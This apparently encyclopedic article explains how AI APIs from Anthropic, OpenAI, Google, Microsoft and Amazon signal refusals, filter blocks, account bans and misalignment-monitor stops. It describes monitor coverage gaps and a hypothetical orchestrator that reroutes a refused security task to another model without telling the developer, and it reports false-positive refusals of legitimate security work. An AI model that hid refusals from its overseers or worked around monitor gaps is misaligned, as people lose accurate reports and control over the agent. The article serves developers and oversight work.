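# Machine-readable refusal signals in AI model APIs

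## What a refusal signal is and who sends it

An application programming interface, or API, lets one program use another over a network. Companies that train large language models, such as Anthropic and OpenAI, sell access to them through APIs. A developer's program sends a request, and the model's answer comes back as data. Sometimes the model, or a filter around it, declines the request on safety or policy grounds. A person can recognize a refusal by reading "I can't help with that," but a program needs the same information in a fixed place and form. A refusal signal is any field, value or error code in the response that supplies this information.

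Machine-readable refusal signals are most needed in agents, programs in which a model works through a long task by calling tools and sometimes other models. In an agent, code usually receives a refusal first and has to act on it.

### A request and its response

A request to a language model contains a few named values: the model that should answer, the conversation so far, and a cap on the answer's length in tokens (word fragments). It travels over HTTP, the protocol of the web, which attaches a three-digit status code to every reply. Codes in the 200s mean that the server handled the request. Codes in the 400s and 500s indicate errors, such as 429 when a program has sent too many requests in a short time. The body follows the status code. It is structured text that contains the answer and some information about it.

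One field in an API response gives the reason the model stopped writing. Anthropic calls it the stop reason, and OpenAI calls it the finish reason. The November 2026 version of Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* lists seven possible values, including "refusal". Other values indicate that the model finished, reached the length cap, or is waiting for the program to run a tool and return the result.

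Anthropic's API returns an error when processing fails and includes a stop reason in successful responses. A refusal by one of Anthropic's safety filters counts as a successful response. The developer guide *Refusals and fallback* gives a sample (November 2026) with status 200, an empty answer, the stop reason "refusal", the policy area "cyber" and a one-sentence explanation. The sample shows 412 input tokens and no output tokens.

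Counting a refusal as a success makes some sense. Software often reacts to a server error by waiting a moment and resending the same request, which is mostly wasted effort after a refusal. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* (November 2026) warns that a second attempt on the same model usually ends in another refusal. The drawback is that a team that watches only its error rate will miss refusals. Batch jobs, in which a developer submits many requests together, also label a refused request "succeeded".

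Code that doesn't check the stop reason can also mistake a refusal for the start of a helpful answer. Responses often stream, arriving piece by piece as the model writes them, and a filter can stop them partway through. The sample response in Anthropic's *Migrating to Claude 4* (2025) breaks off after "I would be happy to assist you. You can", and only the stop reason shows the refusal. As of 2026, Anthropic advises discarding such fragments.

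### Three sources of refusal

Some refusals arrive as HTTP errors, and others arrive with no signal. The form depends largely on where the refusal came from.

The model itself can write a refusal. Training has taught it to turn down certain requests, and it judges whether to write a particular answer in the conversation at hand. It refuses in ordinary sentences, sometimes offering related help. The API treats this refusal like any other answer, and Anthropic's documentation of November 2026 still describes it as a standard text response. Because models choose their words partly at random, the same request can be refused once and answered in full the next time.

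A classifier refusal comes from a separate filter, typically a trained model, that sorts text into permitted and restricted. It may read the request before the main model starts, or the output as it is being written. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* record both kinds of check for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. The classifier judges whether a request falls in an area that the provider restricts, such as malware or dangerous laboratory methods. The request here includes the whole conversation. Anthropic instructs developers to remove or rephrase the turn that set off the filter, or to clear the history, because otherwise every later message is refused too, however harmless.

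Anthropic acknowledges, in the table that defines its policy areas, that benign cybersecurity work can trigger the cyber category and beneficial life-science work can trigger the biology category. The rate of these false positives is harder to find. One indirect clue is that since September 2026 Anthropic has charged for refusals that arrive before any output only in categories where it measures few false positives, and cyber is not among them. In June 2026, yurukusa, who runs an independent page about Anthropic's coding agent, described people who could not get help with flashing their own circuit boards or auditing their own systems. These complaints don't establish a rate, but they match the type of case Anthropic describes.

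An account block is a limit that the provider places on a user or an organisation after repeated flags. OpenAI describes one in undated documentation for its GPT-6 Cyber model. If suspicious cybersecurity activity in a customer's traffic passes certain thresholds, OpenAI may temporarily withdraw access, and requests then return a distinct error code. This applies to organisations whose data OpenAI retains. OpenAI's *Safety checks* (also undated) describes a stricter block for the GPT-5 models. After a high-confidence violation, all future requests with that end user's identifier return an error, and OpenAI "cannot currently unblock an individual identifier". Because an account block applies to the user or organisation, it also stops harmless requests, such as a question about spreadsheet formulas, and rewording them does not help.

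It is often unclear who the customer is, because a developer's company holds the account but the company's own users, perhaps thousands of them, type the requests. Alvarez (2025), in *unexpected OpenAI API Resource Block*, reported on a Microsoft help forum that Microsoft's Azure cloud, which also offers OpenAI's models, had blocked a whole service with a 403 error. Medical students on the platform sometimes uploaded study material with explicit terminology, and Alvarez had expected the API to refuse only the offending request. This is one side of a dispute, but the posted error text does not identify any request, so the developer could not have found the cause from it. *Clearer Warning Messages When Requests Exceed the Scope of Information*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, makes a stronger complaint, that the model answers an end user's requests without objection and OpenAI then shuts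 off the developer for them.

Both companies have since offered a way to target blocks more precisely. If a developer attaches a label to each end user, OpenAI may suspend a single user instead of the entire organisation. Anthropic launched a similar scheme, user profiles, on 20 October 2026, and the next day added fields that show whether it has restricted or banned a particular end customer.

In practice, judging a request and judging a customer are less distinct than these definitions suggest. Under Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (October 2026), security professionals who prove their credentials face fewer classifier blocks, so two customers can send the same text and get different results. By contrast, OpenAI announced a plan to replace account-level checks with request-level ones in most cases, in *Cyber Safety*, a page from the time of its GPT-5.3-Codex coding model. OpenAI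 also shows a notice when an extra automated check delays a response, but the notice does not by itself mean that the user broke a rule, according to *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* (undated).

### A short history

Providers added these signals piecemeal, starting with a finish reason for filtered content. Its exact starting date is hard to establish. *How to Fix "Request blocked by safety system" in the OpenAI API*, a March 2026 troubleshooting guide from the software agency Rapidevelopers, still advises developers to check for it. On its own, the value shows that a filter intervened but not which policy was at issue.

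In August 2024 OpenAI added a signal for refusals written by the model. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) announced a mode in which the model's output must fit a template that the developer supplies. At each step the system rules out every token that would break the template, so the developer's program can rely on the format of the output. A refusal does not fit a template for, say, a table of late orders, so OpenAI gave refusals a separate text field named "refusal". In the sample response that field holds an apology while the finish reason is "stop", the value for an ordinary ending, so code that checked only the finish reason would have mistaken the refusal for a finished answer.

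Anthropic introduced its refusal stop reason with the Claude 4 models, which launched on 22 May 2025. It attributed the new value to the models' increased intelligence and asked developers to update their applications. At first, the signal came without a message for users. Anthropic's documentation from the second half of 2025 noted that "no additional refusal message is included" and left the wording to developers. Anthropic's 2025 guide to stop reasons suggested rephrasing the request.

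On 28 May 2026 Anthropic announced that the details attached to a refusal were "now publicly documented", which suggests that the API had been returning them for a while. The details were a plain-language explanation and a refusal category, which at that point could be cyber, biology or empty. Their stated purpose was to let an application handle different classes of refusal differently. Twelve days later, alongside Claude Fable 5, Anthropic introduced an optional setting that re-runs a refused request on another model, which is known as fallback. By November 2026 the table in Anthropic's guide to stop reasons had been updated to recommend reading a refusal's details and retrying on a fallback model.

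Within about eighteen months, the recommended response to a refusal changed from revising the request to switching models. In 2025 Anthropic said that future versions would use the one stop reason for all types of refusal. According to the November 2026 page, this consolidation continues, but the page still lists the same three formats: a stop reason for classifier refusals, a 400 error for input that fails validation, and plain text for refusals that the model writes.

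### Who receives the signal

A refusal signal starts at the provider and may pass through several programs before any person sees it. Many applications reach their models through a gateway, software that presents several vendors through one interface. Behind the gateway there may be a system of agents, in which an orchestrator, a program or model in charge of the job, divides the work among subagents with narrow tasks. The end user who asked for the job is at the far end of the chain. Not every system has all of these links, and in some the orchestrator calls the provider directly.

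Each link has its own format for results. Strands Agents, a toolkit for building agents, has separate stop reasons for filtered content, for a guardrail that stepped in and for a refusal, so someone had to decide which of these each vendor's signal maps to. Programs using Anthropic's agent toolkit once had to search the raw stream of events to find a refusal, according to Anthropic's *Stop reasons* (undated). The final result now includes the stop reason. In Anthropic's hosted agent service, as of November 2026, a refused turn can still end with the stop reason for a normal finish, so a program also has to check a second field.

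Each party also has different information. The provider has the text of the request and the classifier's verdict, but knows little about the job the request belongs to. The orchestrator knows what the job is. Often only the end user can confirm that the system under test is their own.

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to clean up an old login service. The orchestrator assigns one subagent to update the outdated libraries and another to write the missing tests. A third must check whether a known bug in the password form still exists, which requires writing an input that tries to exploit it. The classifier flags this request, and within moments the API returns status 200 with no text, the stop reason "refusal" and the category "cyber".

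The orchestrator can read that field, stop the subtask and tell the developer that the provider declined a security check. It can also resend the request to another model, all well within a second. Anthropic's documentation recommends the retry and supplies the tools for it, which is reasonable for a developer testing their own login form. But the field would hold the same value if the login form belonged to somebody else. It doesn't distinguish a false positive from a correct refusal, or require the orchestrator to either stop or retry. If the second model answers and the orchestrator reports only finished work, the developer may never learn that the first model's provider declined part of the job.

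## Refusal fields, stop reasons and error codes at Anthropic and OpenAI

In the login-form example, the program that runs the third subagent gets its answer as JSON, a text format that stores data as named values. Stripped of the fields that have no bearing on the refusal, the answer looks like this:

```json
{
  "model": "claude-fable-5",
  "content": [],
  "stop_reason": "refusal",
  "stop_details": {
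    "type": "refusal",
    "category": "cyber",
    "explanation": "..."
  }
}
```

The program should read `stop_reason` first. In its documentation of November 2026, Anthropic advises developers to base the decision on that field, or on the `type` inside `stop_details`, and to leave the other values out of it. The empty `content` list is a tempting test, but Claude, Anthropic's family of models, sometimes returns an empty answer after an ordinary finish. Anthropic reports that this typically happens after a tool result, when the model treats its turn as complete. The category is no better as a test, since it can be null on a genuine refusal. A safe check takes a few lines:

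```python
if response.stop_reason == "refusal":
    details = response.stop_details
    category = details.category if details else None
    stop_subtask(category)
```

The `if details` check guards against a missing object, and may no longer be necessary in the main interface, the Messages API. *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026), a June tutorial in Anthropic's cookbook, warned that `stop_details` itself could be null. By late November, Anthropic was telling developers that the object is always present on a refusal and that only its values may be empty.

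In Managed Agents, a hosted service, the stop reason alone may not show a refusal, so client code still needs to check a second field, `stop_details`. Anthropic documented in early November that this field can also be null on a refused turn. It doesn't state whether both fields can fail to indicate a refusal on the same turn.

### Refusal categories and explanations

Besides the category and the explanation, developers who use fallback may find fields in `stop_details` that concern the retry.

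The explanation is for display only. Anthropic warns that its wording isn't stable, and the wording differs between the company's own samples. In June the sample text for a cyber refusal began "This request triggered restrictions on violative cyber content". The November sample reads "This request was declined because it could enable cyber harm." A program that searched for the word "restrictions" would have worked on the first and failed on the second. Both samples mostly restate the category, so an orchestrator that reads them learns the general area of the problem but not which passage of the request triggered the filter.

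The list of categories grew from two named values in May 2026 to five by late November:

| `category` | What the request could involve | Harmless work that can also trigger it |
|---|---|---|
| `"cyber"` | Cyber harm, such as writing malware or exploits | Ordinary security work |
| `"bio"` | Biological harm, such as dangerous laboratory methods | Beneficial life-science research |
| `"frontier_llm"` | Building AI models that compete with Anthropic's | Ordinary machine-learning work |
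| `"reasoning_extraction"` | Making the model write out its internal reasoning | Prompts that ask for a scratchpad or a reasoning field |
| `"general_harms"` | Any usage-policy area outside the other four | Ordinary work of many kinds |
| `null` | No named category | Anthropic gives no example |

Two of these categories have little to do with danger to the public. Anthropic restricts help with competing models under its commercial terms. When it introduced `"reasoning_extraction"` in June, it tied the category to the parts of its terms of service that forbid reverse engineering its models or duplicating their outputs. So a company that counts every refusal as an attempt at something harmful will misjudge some of its staff. For example, it could group an engineer who asks for help training a small language model with someone who asks for malware.

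The reasoning category is also the easiest to trigger through a formatting choice. Many developers ask a model to think in a marked section before it answers, or put a "reasoning" field in its output template, and Anthropic lists both as common causes. The wording can be in the system prompt (instructions the developer attaches to every request), in a tool's description, or in a skill, a reusable set of instructions that an agent loads. If the login-form subagent used a tool with a "trace" field for its private notes, the provider might refuse the subtask for a reason unrelated to login forms. The developer would have to find and remove the phrase that caused the refusal. Anthropic suggests asking for a short explanation of the result instead of the full reasoning, and contacting support if a reworded request still fails.

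Code has to handle the null value explicitly. Anthropic describes it as "a normal, permanent value, not a placeholder", so developers can't count on a later version to fill it in. Null made sense in May, when there were two categories and much of the policy fell outside them. Its meaning is less clear now that `"general_harms"` covers the rest of the usage policy, and Anthropic doesn't explain the difference. A program probably has to treat both as refusals of unknown subject.

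### Timing, batches and conversation history

When a classifier stops an answer partway through, the fragment is easy to discard if the whole response arrives at once. In a stream, the stop reason comes after the text. According to Anthropic, the stop reason is null in the opening `message_start` event, and the actual value arrives with its details in a later `message_delta` event. A chat window that shows each word as it arrives will already have displayed the fragment by then, so it needs a way to remove it.

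In an agent, the fragment may include a tool call, an instruction to the agent's software to run a command or edit a file. Bricken and colleagues note that a tool call that was cut off is not valid JSON, and they advise developers to omit it when they continue the conversation. But a call that finished before the cut would still parse, so it is safer for an agent to wait for the stop reason before it runs anything from the response.

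Batch jobs hide the refusal one level down. Each result has an outer label, which records whether the API processed the item, and the model's message sits inside it:

```json
{
  "result": {
    "type": "succeeded",
    "message": { "stop_reason": "refusal", "content": [] }
  }
}
```

If Anthropic's classifiers decline 300 items in a batch of 10,000, a job that loads every "succeeded" result into a database will write 300 blank rows, which someone may later mistake for empty documents. Anthropic includes the same `stop_details` object in batch results, so a program can find the refused items by checking either `stop_reason` or `stop_details` inside each message.

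The program also has to remove the flagged text from the conversation history before it continues. Anthropic's sample code does this by clearing the entire message list. Little is lost in a customer-service chat, but an agent several hours into a job may have to start over, because its history contains file contents, test results and earlier decisions.

Removing one turn discards less of the conversation than clearing the history, but the program has to know which turn to remove, and none of the documented fields identifies it. The classifier takes the whole conversation into account, not just the latest turn, so a passage from a web page that the agent read ten turns ago might have contributed. For `"reasoning_extraction"`, clearing the history may not help, because the wording that triggers it can be in the system prompt, which remains after the reset. Anthropic makes an exception for this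 category and tells developers to change the prompt.

### Whether model-written refusals carry the stop reason

Anthropic has published two incompatible accounts of what happens when the model itself declines a request. Bricken and colleagues wrote that classifier blocks and the model's own refusals both return the stop reason "refusal", but the table of refusal formats in Anthropic's documentation lists the model's own refusals as plain text.

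The second account is more reliable. The tutorial dates from 9 June 2026, the launch day of Claude Fable 5, and makes the claim in one passing sentence. The table that contradicts it was still in place on 23 November, and a week later Anthropic attributed the "refusal" value to safety classifiers alone. The tutorial may have described Anthropic's plan to bring every refusal under that one stop reason as if it were already in effect. Anthropic's advice still mentioned the plan on 8 November but no longer did by 23 November. The edit may have been only tidying, but it leaves developers with no stated reason to expect the change soon.

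All of this is based on documentation, and a developer who needs certainty about a particular model can log its responses and check. Until then, a response with the stop reason "refusal" can be treated as a refusal, but one with the value for a normal finish may contain either a helpful answer or a polite refusal written as ordinary text.

New values also arrive without much warning. The code editor Zed (2025) shipped support for the refusal stop reason one day after the Claude 4 launch. Software that is updated more slowly may receive values it doesn't recognize. Anthropic's sample handler has a separate branch for refusals, but it sends every unlisted value to the same default branch as a normal finish, which returns the text. Code that copied this handler before a new value was added would treat the new outcome as a completed answer. A default branch that stops and logs the unknown value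 is safer.

### OpenAI's refusal text and filter results

OpenAI has two main text interfaces, the older Chat Completions API and the newer Responses API. Each reports a refusal in the model's words in one place and output cut off by a filter in another. The details below come from OpenAI's guide to structured outputs, which is undated, but some of its samples call GPT-5.6, a 2026 model.

In Chat Completions, the refusal is a string beside the place where the answer would be:

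```json
{
  "choices": [{
    "finish_reason": "stop",
    "message": { "refusal": "I can't help with that request." }
  }]
}
```

A program can detect a refusal by checking whether `refusal` contains any text. The text has no category or fixed wording, so the program can show it to a person but would have to interpret it to tell whether the subject was security or biology.

The Responses API returns a list of output items, and a message among them can have several parts. Each part has a type. An ordinary part has the type `output_text`, and a refusal has its own:

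```json
{
  "output": [{
    "type": "message",
    "content": [
      { "type": "refusal", "refusal": "I can't help with that request." }
    ]
  }]
}
```

A program should go through all the parts, because the first item in the output isn't necessarily a message. The order of checks matters too. OpenAI's Go sample for JSON output checks for a refusal and exits before parsing anything. The Python version prints the refusal and continues to the test for a normal finish, with a comment telling developers to handle the refusal themselves. Since a refusal can come with the finish reason "stop", code copied from the Python sample without an early exit will go on to process an answer that doesn't exist.

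When OpenAI's API streams a response, refusal text arrives in events named `response.refusal.delta` and normal text in events named `response.output_text.delta`. A program can therefore recognize a refusal from its first fragment, earlier than with Anthropic's stop reason. A program loses this advantage if it treats both kinds of event the same way, as one of OpenAI's samples does by printing them identically. That is fine for a demonstration, but anything that reads the printed output can no longer use the event type to identify a refusal.

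Filtered output looks different. In Chat Completions the finish reason is "content_filter". In Responses the status is "incomplete", and a second field gives the cause:

```json
{
  "status": "incomplete",
  "incomplete_details": { "reason": "content_filter" }
}
```

The same field has the value "max_output_tokens" when the answer reached its length cap. Code that checks only for "incomplete" and then asks the model to continue will treat a filtered answer as one that was cut off for length. For a filtered answer, the program gets only the value "content_filter" here, with no policy area or message to show the user.

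It is also unclear who wrote the refusal string. In the text of the guide, OpenAI attributes refusals to the model. In the code sample comments, it attributes them to "the OpenAI safety system" and then mentions an explanation that the model generated. One of those comments directs readers to the `content` field for the explanation, but the line of code under it reads `refusal`. The code is the more reliable source for the field name. The documentation supports only the conclusion that the model probably made the decision to refuse.

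### Error codes for users and organisations

The signals described so far each concern one answer. OpenAI also returns errors based on a longer record, and a program that handles them like ordinary refusals will waste effort.

OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, as of November 2026, describes two situations that produce the code `cyber_policy`. For most organisations, it means that OpenAI has temporarily withdrawn access to the model. No request will get through until access returns. The withdrawal lasts seven days, though a customer who thinks it mistaken can ask support to end it sooner. Organisations with zero data retention, an arrangement under which OpenAI does not keep their requests, can also get the code when a safeguard finds a single request suspicious. In that case, a reworded or different request may well succeed. Because the code is the same in both situations, a program needs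 to be told whether its organisation has zero data retention. If it does, the program may still have to send a harmless request to find out which situation applies.

The `safety_identifier` field in a developer's requests lets OpenAI suspend one user instead of a whole organisation. OpenAI suggests creating the identifier by hashing an email address or internal user ID into a fixed string of characters, so that OpenAI can recognize the same user again without learning who they are. OpenAI uses human review and warnings before it restricts a single user for suspicious cyber activity. The identifier does not carry over between OpenAI's interfaces, so an application that adds voice calls through the Realtime API has to send it there as well.

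OpenAI has graduated safeguards for the GPT-5 models, which in June 2026 were aimed mainly at risky biology and chemistry. The mildest is to delay a streamed response while OpenAI runs further checks. If the checks fail, the request stops before any text appears. Organisations that repeatedly reach high risk levels get an error and a warning email, and lose access to GPT-5 if the requests continue past a deadline, usually of seven days. The severe step for a single user is the permanent "identifier blocked" error. OpenAI documents this error by its phrase and gives no code to match, which makes it awkward for software to detect reliably. A program that receives the error should stop sending that user's requests, and OpenAI also expects developers to keep a blocked user from returning under a new account.

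Anthropic handles the equivalent case outside the response. Its user profiles have an `enforcement_status` field, and a platform can list all profiles that are restricted or banned. In October 2026, Anthropic also announced webhooks, available in beta on request. These are messages that Anthropic's server sends to the developer's server when Anthropic restricts or bans an end customer, and again when the measure ends.

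### Conversations stopped for an agent's conduct

The third OpenAI code judges the agent. In OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, the company describes a system that reviews a model's reasoning and actions to see whether it is interpreting its instructions properly. It watches for consequential steps, such as moving sensitive data or deleting things. The page is undated, though a sample alert has a timestamp of 25 August 2026. When the system blocks a request before a stream begins, the API returns HTTP status 403 and an error:

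```json
{
  "error": {
    "type": "invalid_request_error",
    "code": "misalignment_policy_violation"
  }
}
```

The `type` is misleading here, since its name suggests a badly formed request. OpenAI tells developers to match the `code`.

A subagent updating the login service's libraries could delete a folder of customer settings before anyone raises a concern, because the monitor works asynchronously, reviewing the work while the agent carries on. The subagent's next request would then fail with the 403. The error stops further work in that conversation but does not restore the folder. OpenAI says the application should halt further actions, not retry automatically, keep the records, and show the matter to the person responsible, who compares the agent's actions with the intended task.

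A flag of this kind is weaker evidence than the code's name implies. OpenAI states that it establishes neither a violation by the user nor an error by the agent, and that the monitor can flag legitimate work. OpenAI's undated help page *Why was my chat paused or ended as a precaution?* explains that people can review the findings on a paused chat and, where the option is available, let it continue. A conversation stopped through the API, however, cannot resume. The orchestrator could presumably start a new conversation for the same task, since the error itself would not prevent that. OpenAI instructs developers not to retry the blocked workflow, but they have to build that restriction in themselves.

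The absence of this error also doesn't show that an agent behaved well. The monitor can stop a conversation only when it can recognize the next request as a continuation of it. It can do this for Responses requests that use persisted reasoning, an open WebSocket connection or OpenAI's compaction feature, all of which carry context from one call to the next. For other Responses requests on covered models, OpenAI still monitors and can send alerts, but doesn't stop the conversation. The system doesn't cover Chat Completions. A developer who moves an agent between these settings changes how it is supervised, perhaps without meaning to.

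### The safety alert object

Alerts reach the developer through a webhook event called `safety.alert.created`, which carries only an identifier. The developer's server then requests the alert itself, using a key with a dedicated permission. The example in OpenAI's *Retrieve a safety alert* has nine fields, and these are the ones that matter most to a program:

```json
{
  "object": "safety.alert",
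  "response_id": "resp_123",
  "error_type": "potentially_unintended_data_access",
  "reason": "Potentially unintended data access.",
  "request_paused": true
}
```

`error_type` has four possible values. Three cover potentially unintended data transfer, data access and destructive activity, and the fourth is "other". OpenAI defines `reason` as a "customer-safe" description derived from `error_type`. In the example, `reason` is the same phrase with spaces and a full stop, so it adds no information. `reason` is null for zero-retention requests.

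OpenAI defines a `request_paused` value of `true` as meaning that the system successfully registered a block. Despite the field's name, this doesn't confirm that the response stopped running, so an operator still has to check the tool logs. The request and response identifiers are probably more useful, because they let the developer find the exact step in the application's own records, where the evidence about the deleted folder would be. OpenAI cautions that the alerts aren't a complete audit history, so an application that relied on them instead of its own logs could miss a step.

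### The two vendors compared

| Signal | Who decided | What was judged | Reason given | Visible as an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, stop reason "refusal" | Safety classifier | The request in its conversation, or the output so far | One of five categories or null, with a sentence | No |
| Anthropic, refusal in text | The model | The request in its conversation | The model's own words | No |
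| OpenAI, `refusal` string or part | Probably the model | The request | The model's own words | No |
| OpenAI, "content_filter" | Filter | The output | None beyond the value | No |
| OpenAI, `cyber_policy` | Automated safeguards, with human review before limits on one user | One request, or a record of activity | The policy area, in the code | Yes |
| OpenAI, "identifier blocked" | Monitoring systems | One end user's record | None beyond the phrase | Yes |
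| OpenAI, `misalignment_policy_violation` | Monitoring system | The agent's reasoning and actions | A broad type, in a separate alert | Yes |

Anthropic and OpenAI use "refusal" for different events. In an Anthropic response, it means that a separate classifier filter refused the request. Anthropic gives a category for that refusal but has no field for a refusal by the model itself. In an OpenAI response, the "refusal" field holds a sentence that appears from the documentation to be written by the model, while the filter's intervention is marked only as "content_filter". A team that merges the two companies' refusals into one "refused" column will be counting different events, and a higher number for one vendor may reflect only which kind of refusal that vendor labels.

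Anthropic and OpenAI both give little detail about why a request failed. Anthropic's category is the most useful signal to a program because it can at least distinguish a security refusal from a refusal of a prompt that asked for a reasoning field. None of the signals identifies the sentence, file or action that caused the problem, so an orchestrator can only guess how to repair the request.

Error monitoring catches decisions about users, organisations and agents but misses nearly all refusals of single answers. However, Anthropic returns a 400 when a request fails its input or copyright checks, so those refusals are counted as errors, mixed with ordinary coding mistakes. Monitoring can also miss `cyber_policy` and misalignment errors, which OpenAI warns can arrive in the middle of a stream. HTTP sends the status code before the body, so a stream that opened with a 200 keeps that code, and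 the software reading the stream has to catch the error itself.

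## Content-filter results at Google, Microsoft and Amazon

Google, Microsoft and Amazon also sell access to language models through their cloud platforms. Anthropic's classifier returns one decision, whereas a cloud content filter typically rates a text in several areas, such as hate speech or violence, and blocks it if any rating reaches a threshold. The response can include the ratings as well as the decision. The customer (the organisation that holds the cloud account) can often change the threshold.

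Suppose a museum uses a model to write two-sentence summaries of propaganda leaflets from the 1930s. A hate-speech filter might block the prompt because it contains the leaflet's text, or block the answer because the summary quotes too much of the leaflet. Both would be false positives, and each company reports them differently.

### Gemini's block reasons and safety ratings

Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters* (July 2026) documents the results for Gemini, Google's family of models. When a filter blocks a prompt, the reason appears in an object called `promptFeedback`:

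```json
{
  "promptFeedback": { "blockReason": "PROHIBITED_CONTENT" },
  "usageMetadata": { "promptTokenCount": 7, "totalTokenCount": 7 }
}
```

When Google blocks a prompt, the response contains no answer and no ratings. Google lists three values for `blockReason`. `PROHIBITED_CONTENT` usually means child sexual abuse material. The other two, `OTHER` and `BLOCKED_REASON_UNSPECIFIED`, don't identify a policy, and `OTHER` may have nothing to do with safety, since Google's description of it includes a reminder that Gemini doesn't support every language. No value corresponds to hate speech, so the museum's leaflet would probably reach the model. If Google did block it, the museum wouldn't find out why.

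A blocked answer is much better documented. The reason is in `finishReason`, and `safetyRatings` holds the scores. This is Google's sample, with two of its four categories and the numerical scores left out:

```json
{
  "candidates": [{
    "finishReason": "SAFETY",
    "safetyRatings": [
      {
        "category": "HARM_CATEGORY_HATE_SPEECH",
        "probability": "NEGLIGIBLE",
        "severity": "HARM_SEVERITY_LOW"
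      },
      {
        "category": "HARM_CATEGORY_DANGEROUS_CONTENT",
        "probability": "HIGH",
        "blocked": true,
        "severity": "HARM_SEVERITY_MEDIUM"
      }
    ]
  }]
}
```

The answer's text is missing because Google clears it after a block. The `blocked` field marks the category that caused the block, which would be hate speech in the museum's case.

Probability is the likelihood that the text belongs to the category, and severity is how harmful it would be if it did. A text can be unlikely to count as dangerous content but very harmful if it does. By default the API considers both scores, and a threshold of `BLOCK_ONLY_HIGH` blocks the text if either one is high. Google's web console considers only probability, so its equivalent setting, "Block few", would allow a text with low probability and high severity that the API would block.

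One of Google's code samples shows the effect of the threshold. It asks for five disrespectful things to say to the universe after stubbing a toe, and tells the model to be as mean as possible. At the strictest setting, `BLOCK_LOW_AND_ABOVE`, Gemini returns no text, because the answer rated medium for harassment on both scores. At `BLOCK_ONLY_HIGH` the same answer would have passed. The response doesn't include the threshold, so a program that receives only the response can't determine whether the answer was blocked because it was especially harsh or because the setting was strict.

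Google lets customers set thresholds for four categories: hate speech, harassment, sexually explicit content and dangerous content. Customers cannot adjust the filters for prohibited content and sensitive personal information, which return the finish reasons `PROHIBITED_CONTENT` and `SPII`. A separate citation filter returns `RECITATION`. The finish reason therefore indicates whether there is a threshold to adjust, which OpenAI's "content_filter" does not.

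Google states that the configurable filters are off by default from Gemini 2.5 Flash onward, but it marks `BLOCK_MEDIUM_AND_ABOVE` as the default in the same page's instructions for raw HTTP requests. The first statement is probably right because it is more specific and names the models. If so, a `SAFETY` block on a recent Gemini model usually means that somebody on the museum's side switched the filter on. A developer who needs to be certain can set the threshold explicitly in every request.

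### Microsoft's error and severity levels

Microsoft's Azure cloud reports a blocked prompt as an error and a blocked answer as a finish reason. This is the sample error that Microsoft gave in November 2025, without its message and an empty `type` field:

```json
{
  "error": {
    "code": "content_filter",
    "param": "prompt",
    "status": 400
  }
}
```

The message "The response was filtered" is misleading because the `param` field shows that the filter stopped the prompt, so no response existed. The full sample has no category either. The museum would know that Azure had rejected the leaflet but would have to work out from the text that hate speech was the likely reason.

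For a blocked answer the HTTP status is 200 and the finish reason is "content_filter", the same value that OpenAI uses in its own API. Azure can add ratings, which Microsoft calls annotations. With these switched on, the museum's blocked summary would look roughly like this:

```json
{
  "choices": [{
    "finish_reason": "content_filter",
    "content_filter_results": {
      "hate": { "filtered": true, "severity": "medium" },
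      "violence": { "filtered": false, "severity": "safe" }
    }
  }]
}
```

If the program requests several alternative answers at once, each has its own finish reason, and the filter may remove one and leave the others. When the response is streamed, the text that arrived before the block stays on the user's screen, as it does with Anthropic.

Azure rates hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm as safe, low, medium or high. In December 2025 it blocked medium and high in all four categories by default. Microsoft's example of low-severity hate is "I hate you! You are so stupid." Hateful terms in a history lesson count as safe, and praise of Nazi symbols counts as high unless the setting is historical, educational or artistic. The result for a leaflet summary therefore depends on whether the classifier recognizes it as history, which is hard when the summary is two sentences that quote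 the original.

A customer can make the filter stricter or more lenient. As of November 2025, customers needed Microsoft's approval to turn it off on OpenAI's models or to use the annotate-only setting, which returns ratings and blocks nothing. Annotate-only would suit the museum, because staff could run a few hundred leaflets through it and count the ones that a given threshold would stop. By March 2026 Microsoft could return annotations even for severity levels that a customer had stopped blocking, so a high severity beside `"filtered": false` means that the filter rated the text as severe but did not block it. A dashboard that counted every high rating as a refusal would overcount refusals.

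Customers have also complained of refusals with no category to explain them. In April 2026, *GPT 5.4 in the deployment always responded with "I'm sorry"* (Xinyu He, 2026) described a deployment that had begun to answer even "hi" with a stock apology. A moderator replied that the problem seemed to come from the system that manages filter settings, where the threshold for the GPT-5 models had been set to high. This explanation is odd because a high threshold normally blocks less. Disabling the web search tool avoided the problem. Later that month, *Azure OpenAI returns "I cannot assist" despite content filters* (Mujtaba, 2026) reported the same sentence in reply to requests about medical appointments, even though the filters for violence and self-harm were already at their most lenient settings.

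An apology in the model's text may not come from the filter, and He's post includes no filter results that would show whether it did. Some blocks seem unexplained because Azure puts the ratings for the prompt in a separate object, `prompt_filter_results`, and the developer looks only at the ratings attached to the answer.

### Amazon's guardrails and filtered content

Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells models from several companies through Bedrock, whose Converse API returns all of their answers in one format. Customers can attach a guardrail, a policy they write, which can forbid topics or words, mask personal details, and filter content such as hate or violence at a strength they choose.

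In April 2026, AWS's *BedrockRuntime / Client / converse* listed nine stop reasons, two of which concern blocked content: `guardrail_intervened` and `content_filtered`. If the museum's guardrail caught the leaflet, the response would contain something like this:

```json
{
  "output": { "message": {
    "role": "assistant",
    "content": [{ "text": "Sorry, this tool can't process that leaflet." }]
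  }},
  "stopReason": "guardrail_intervened",
  "trace": { "guardrail": { "inputAssessment": {
    "museum-guardrail-id": { "contentPolicy": { "filters": [{
      "type": "HATE",
      "confidence": "HIGH",
      "filterStrength": "MEDIUM",
      "action": "BLOCKED"
    }]}}
  }}}
}
```

The museum's staff wrote the sentence in `text` when they created the guardrail, and Bedrock returns it where the model's answer would be. A program that copies the text without checking the stop reason will enter "Sorry, this tool can't process that leaflet" in the catalogue as the summary.

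The customer has to switch on the trace. It is the only one of the three formats that puts the rating, `confidence`, beside the setting the customer chose, `filterStrength`, so an operator can see whether a block came from a flagrant text or a strict setting. For a blocked answer, the stop reason is the same, but the assessment appears in `outputAssessments`. Bedrock lets customers write different messages for blocked prompts and blocked answers, so the museum could tell them apart even with the trace off.

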